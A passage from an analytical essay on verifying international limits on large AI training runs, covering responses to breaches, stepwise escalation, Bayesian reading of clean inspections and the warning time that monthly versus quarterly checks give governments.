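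The other side would want the run stopped and the model secured whoever approved it, since an unauthorised model is no safer than an authorised one. If the leaders lied, the other side should then demand access that doesn't depend on their word, and may have to suspend its own obligations or impose sanctions. If an agency disobeyed the leaders, it would make more sense to give them a deadline to shut the project down, inspect that agency more often and make its managers answer for what happened. Broad sanctions in that case would punish the officials who wanted to keep the promise and help those who had opposed it.

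When the evidence is unclear, Baker and colleagues recommend escalating in steps. Inspectors would ask for an explanation, investigate the suspicious site, and then demand more intrusive access. In extreme cases, they could ask the state to switch off some of its clusters while they investigated further. This is expensive, but it stops any breach on those machines before anyone has established who was at fault.

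Responding more gently when an agency has disobeyed its government would give leaders another reason to blame an agency. Governments on the other side may be too willing to believe the excuse, as Washington may have been over the ring magnets in 1996. National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington generally avoids acting on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. That is a sweeping charge from a sceptic, but the temptation to avoid acting is real. One safeguard would be to make the gentler response depend on what the accused government does next, such as giving inspectors access by a fixed date, rather than on a plausible story alone.

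### Confirmed conduct and later plans

If the inspections work and the inspectors find no breach, the state has probably made no large undeclared training run. The inspectors still cannot tell whether its leaders believe in the rule, lack chips, or are waiting for a better moment.

A state that is keeping the rule now but plans to break it next year will pass inspection as easily as a sincere one. Suppose an observer assigns a probability of 0.2 that the state is already cheating, 0.2 that it is complying for now but plans to stop, and 0.6 that it is sincere. Suppose also that the inspection would catch a current cheat nine times in ten. After a clean result, the probabilities become about 0.02, 0.24 and 0.73. Current cheating is now very unlikely, but a planned breach is slightly more likely than before, because some of the probability taken from current cheating shifts to it.

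Agreeing to inspection is some evidence of sincerity, but a patient state might accept inspectors for years and still plan to break the rule.

Inspectors can give their government time to respond to a reversal. If they will notice one before it does much harm, their government can tolerate not knowing the other side's plans. A state with 50,000 H100s would need 58 days for a training run at the threshold. Suppose that inspectors can recognise an undeclared run from any check made after it starts, and that they need ten days to analyse the evidence. With monthly checks, their government would know within about 40 days of the start and would have at least 18 days to respond before the run ended. With quarterly checks, the run could end before inspectors checked. This is why Daley wants monitoring to continue during training. He points out that if inspectors detect a run only after the state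 has trained and copied the model, they have provided information but no warning.

The state might also expel the inspectors or disconnect their sensors before it began. Governments should agree in advance on how they would respond, because 18 days is a short time to reach an agreement.

The warning period is likely to shrink. With twice as many chips, the run would take 29 days and could finish before the report from a monthly check arrived. Better training methods would let a state build an equally capable model without reaching the threshold. Newer models can also gain abilities by using more computation on each answer, without a new training run. The parties would have to revise the threshold often, and each time they would have to decide again how much access is enough.

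Inspection is much less useful for checking pledges about how soldiers use AI, which a brigade can break overnight. Harack and colleagues judge that detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons are barely verifiable now and would be only partly verifiable after five years of serious effort.
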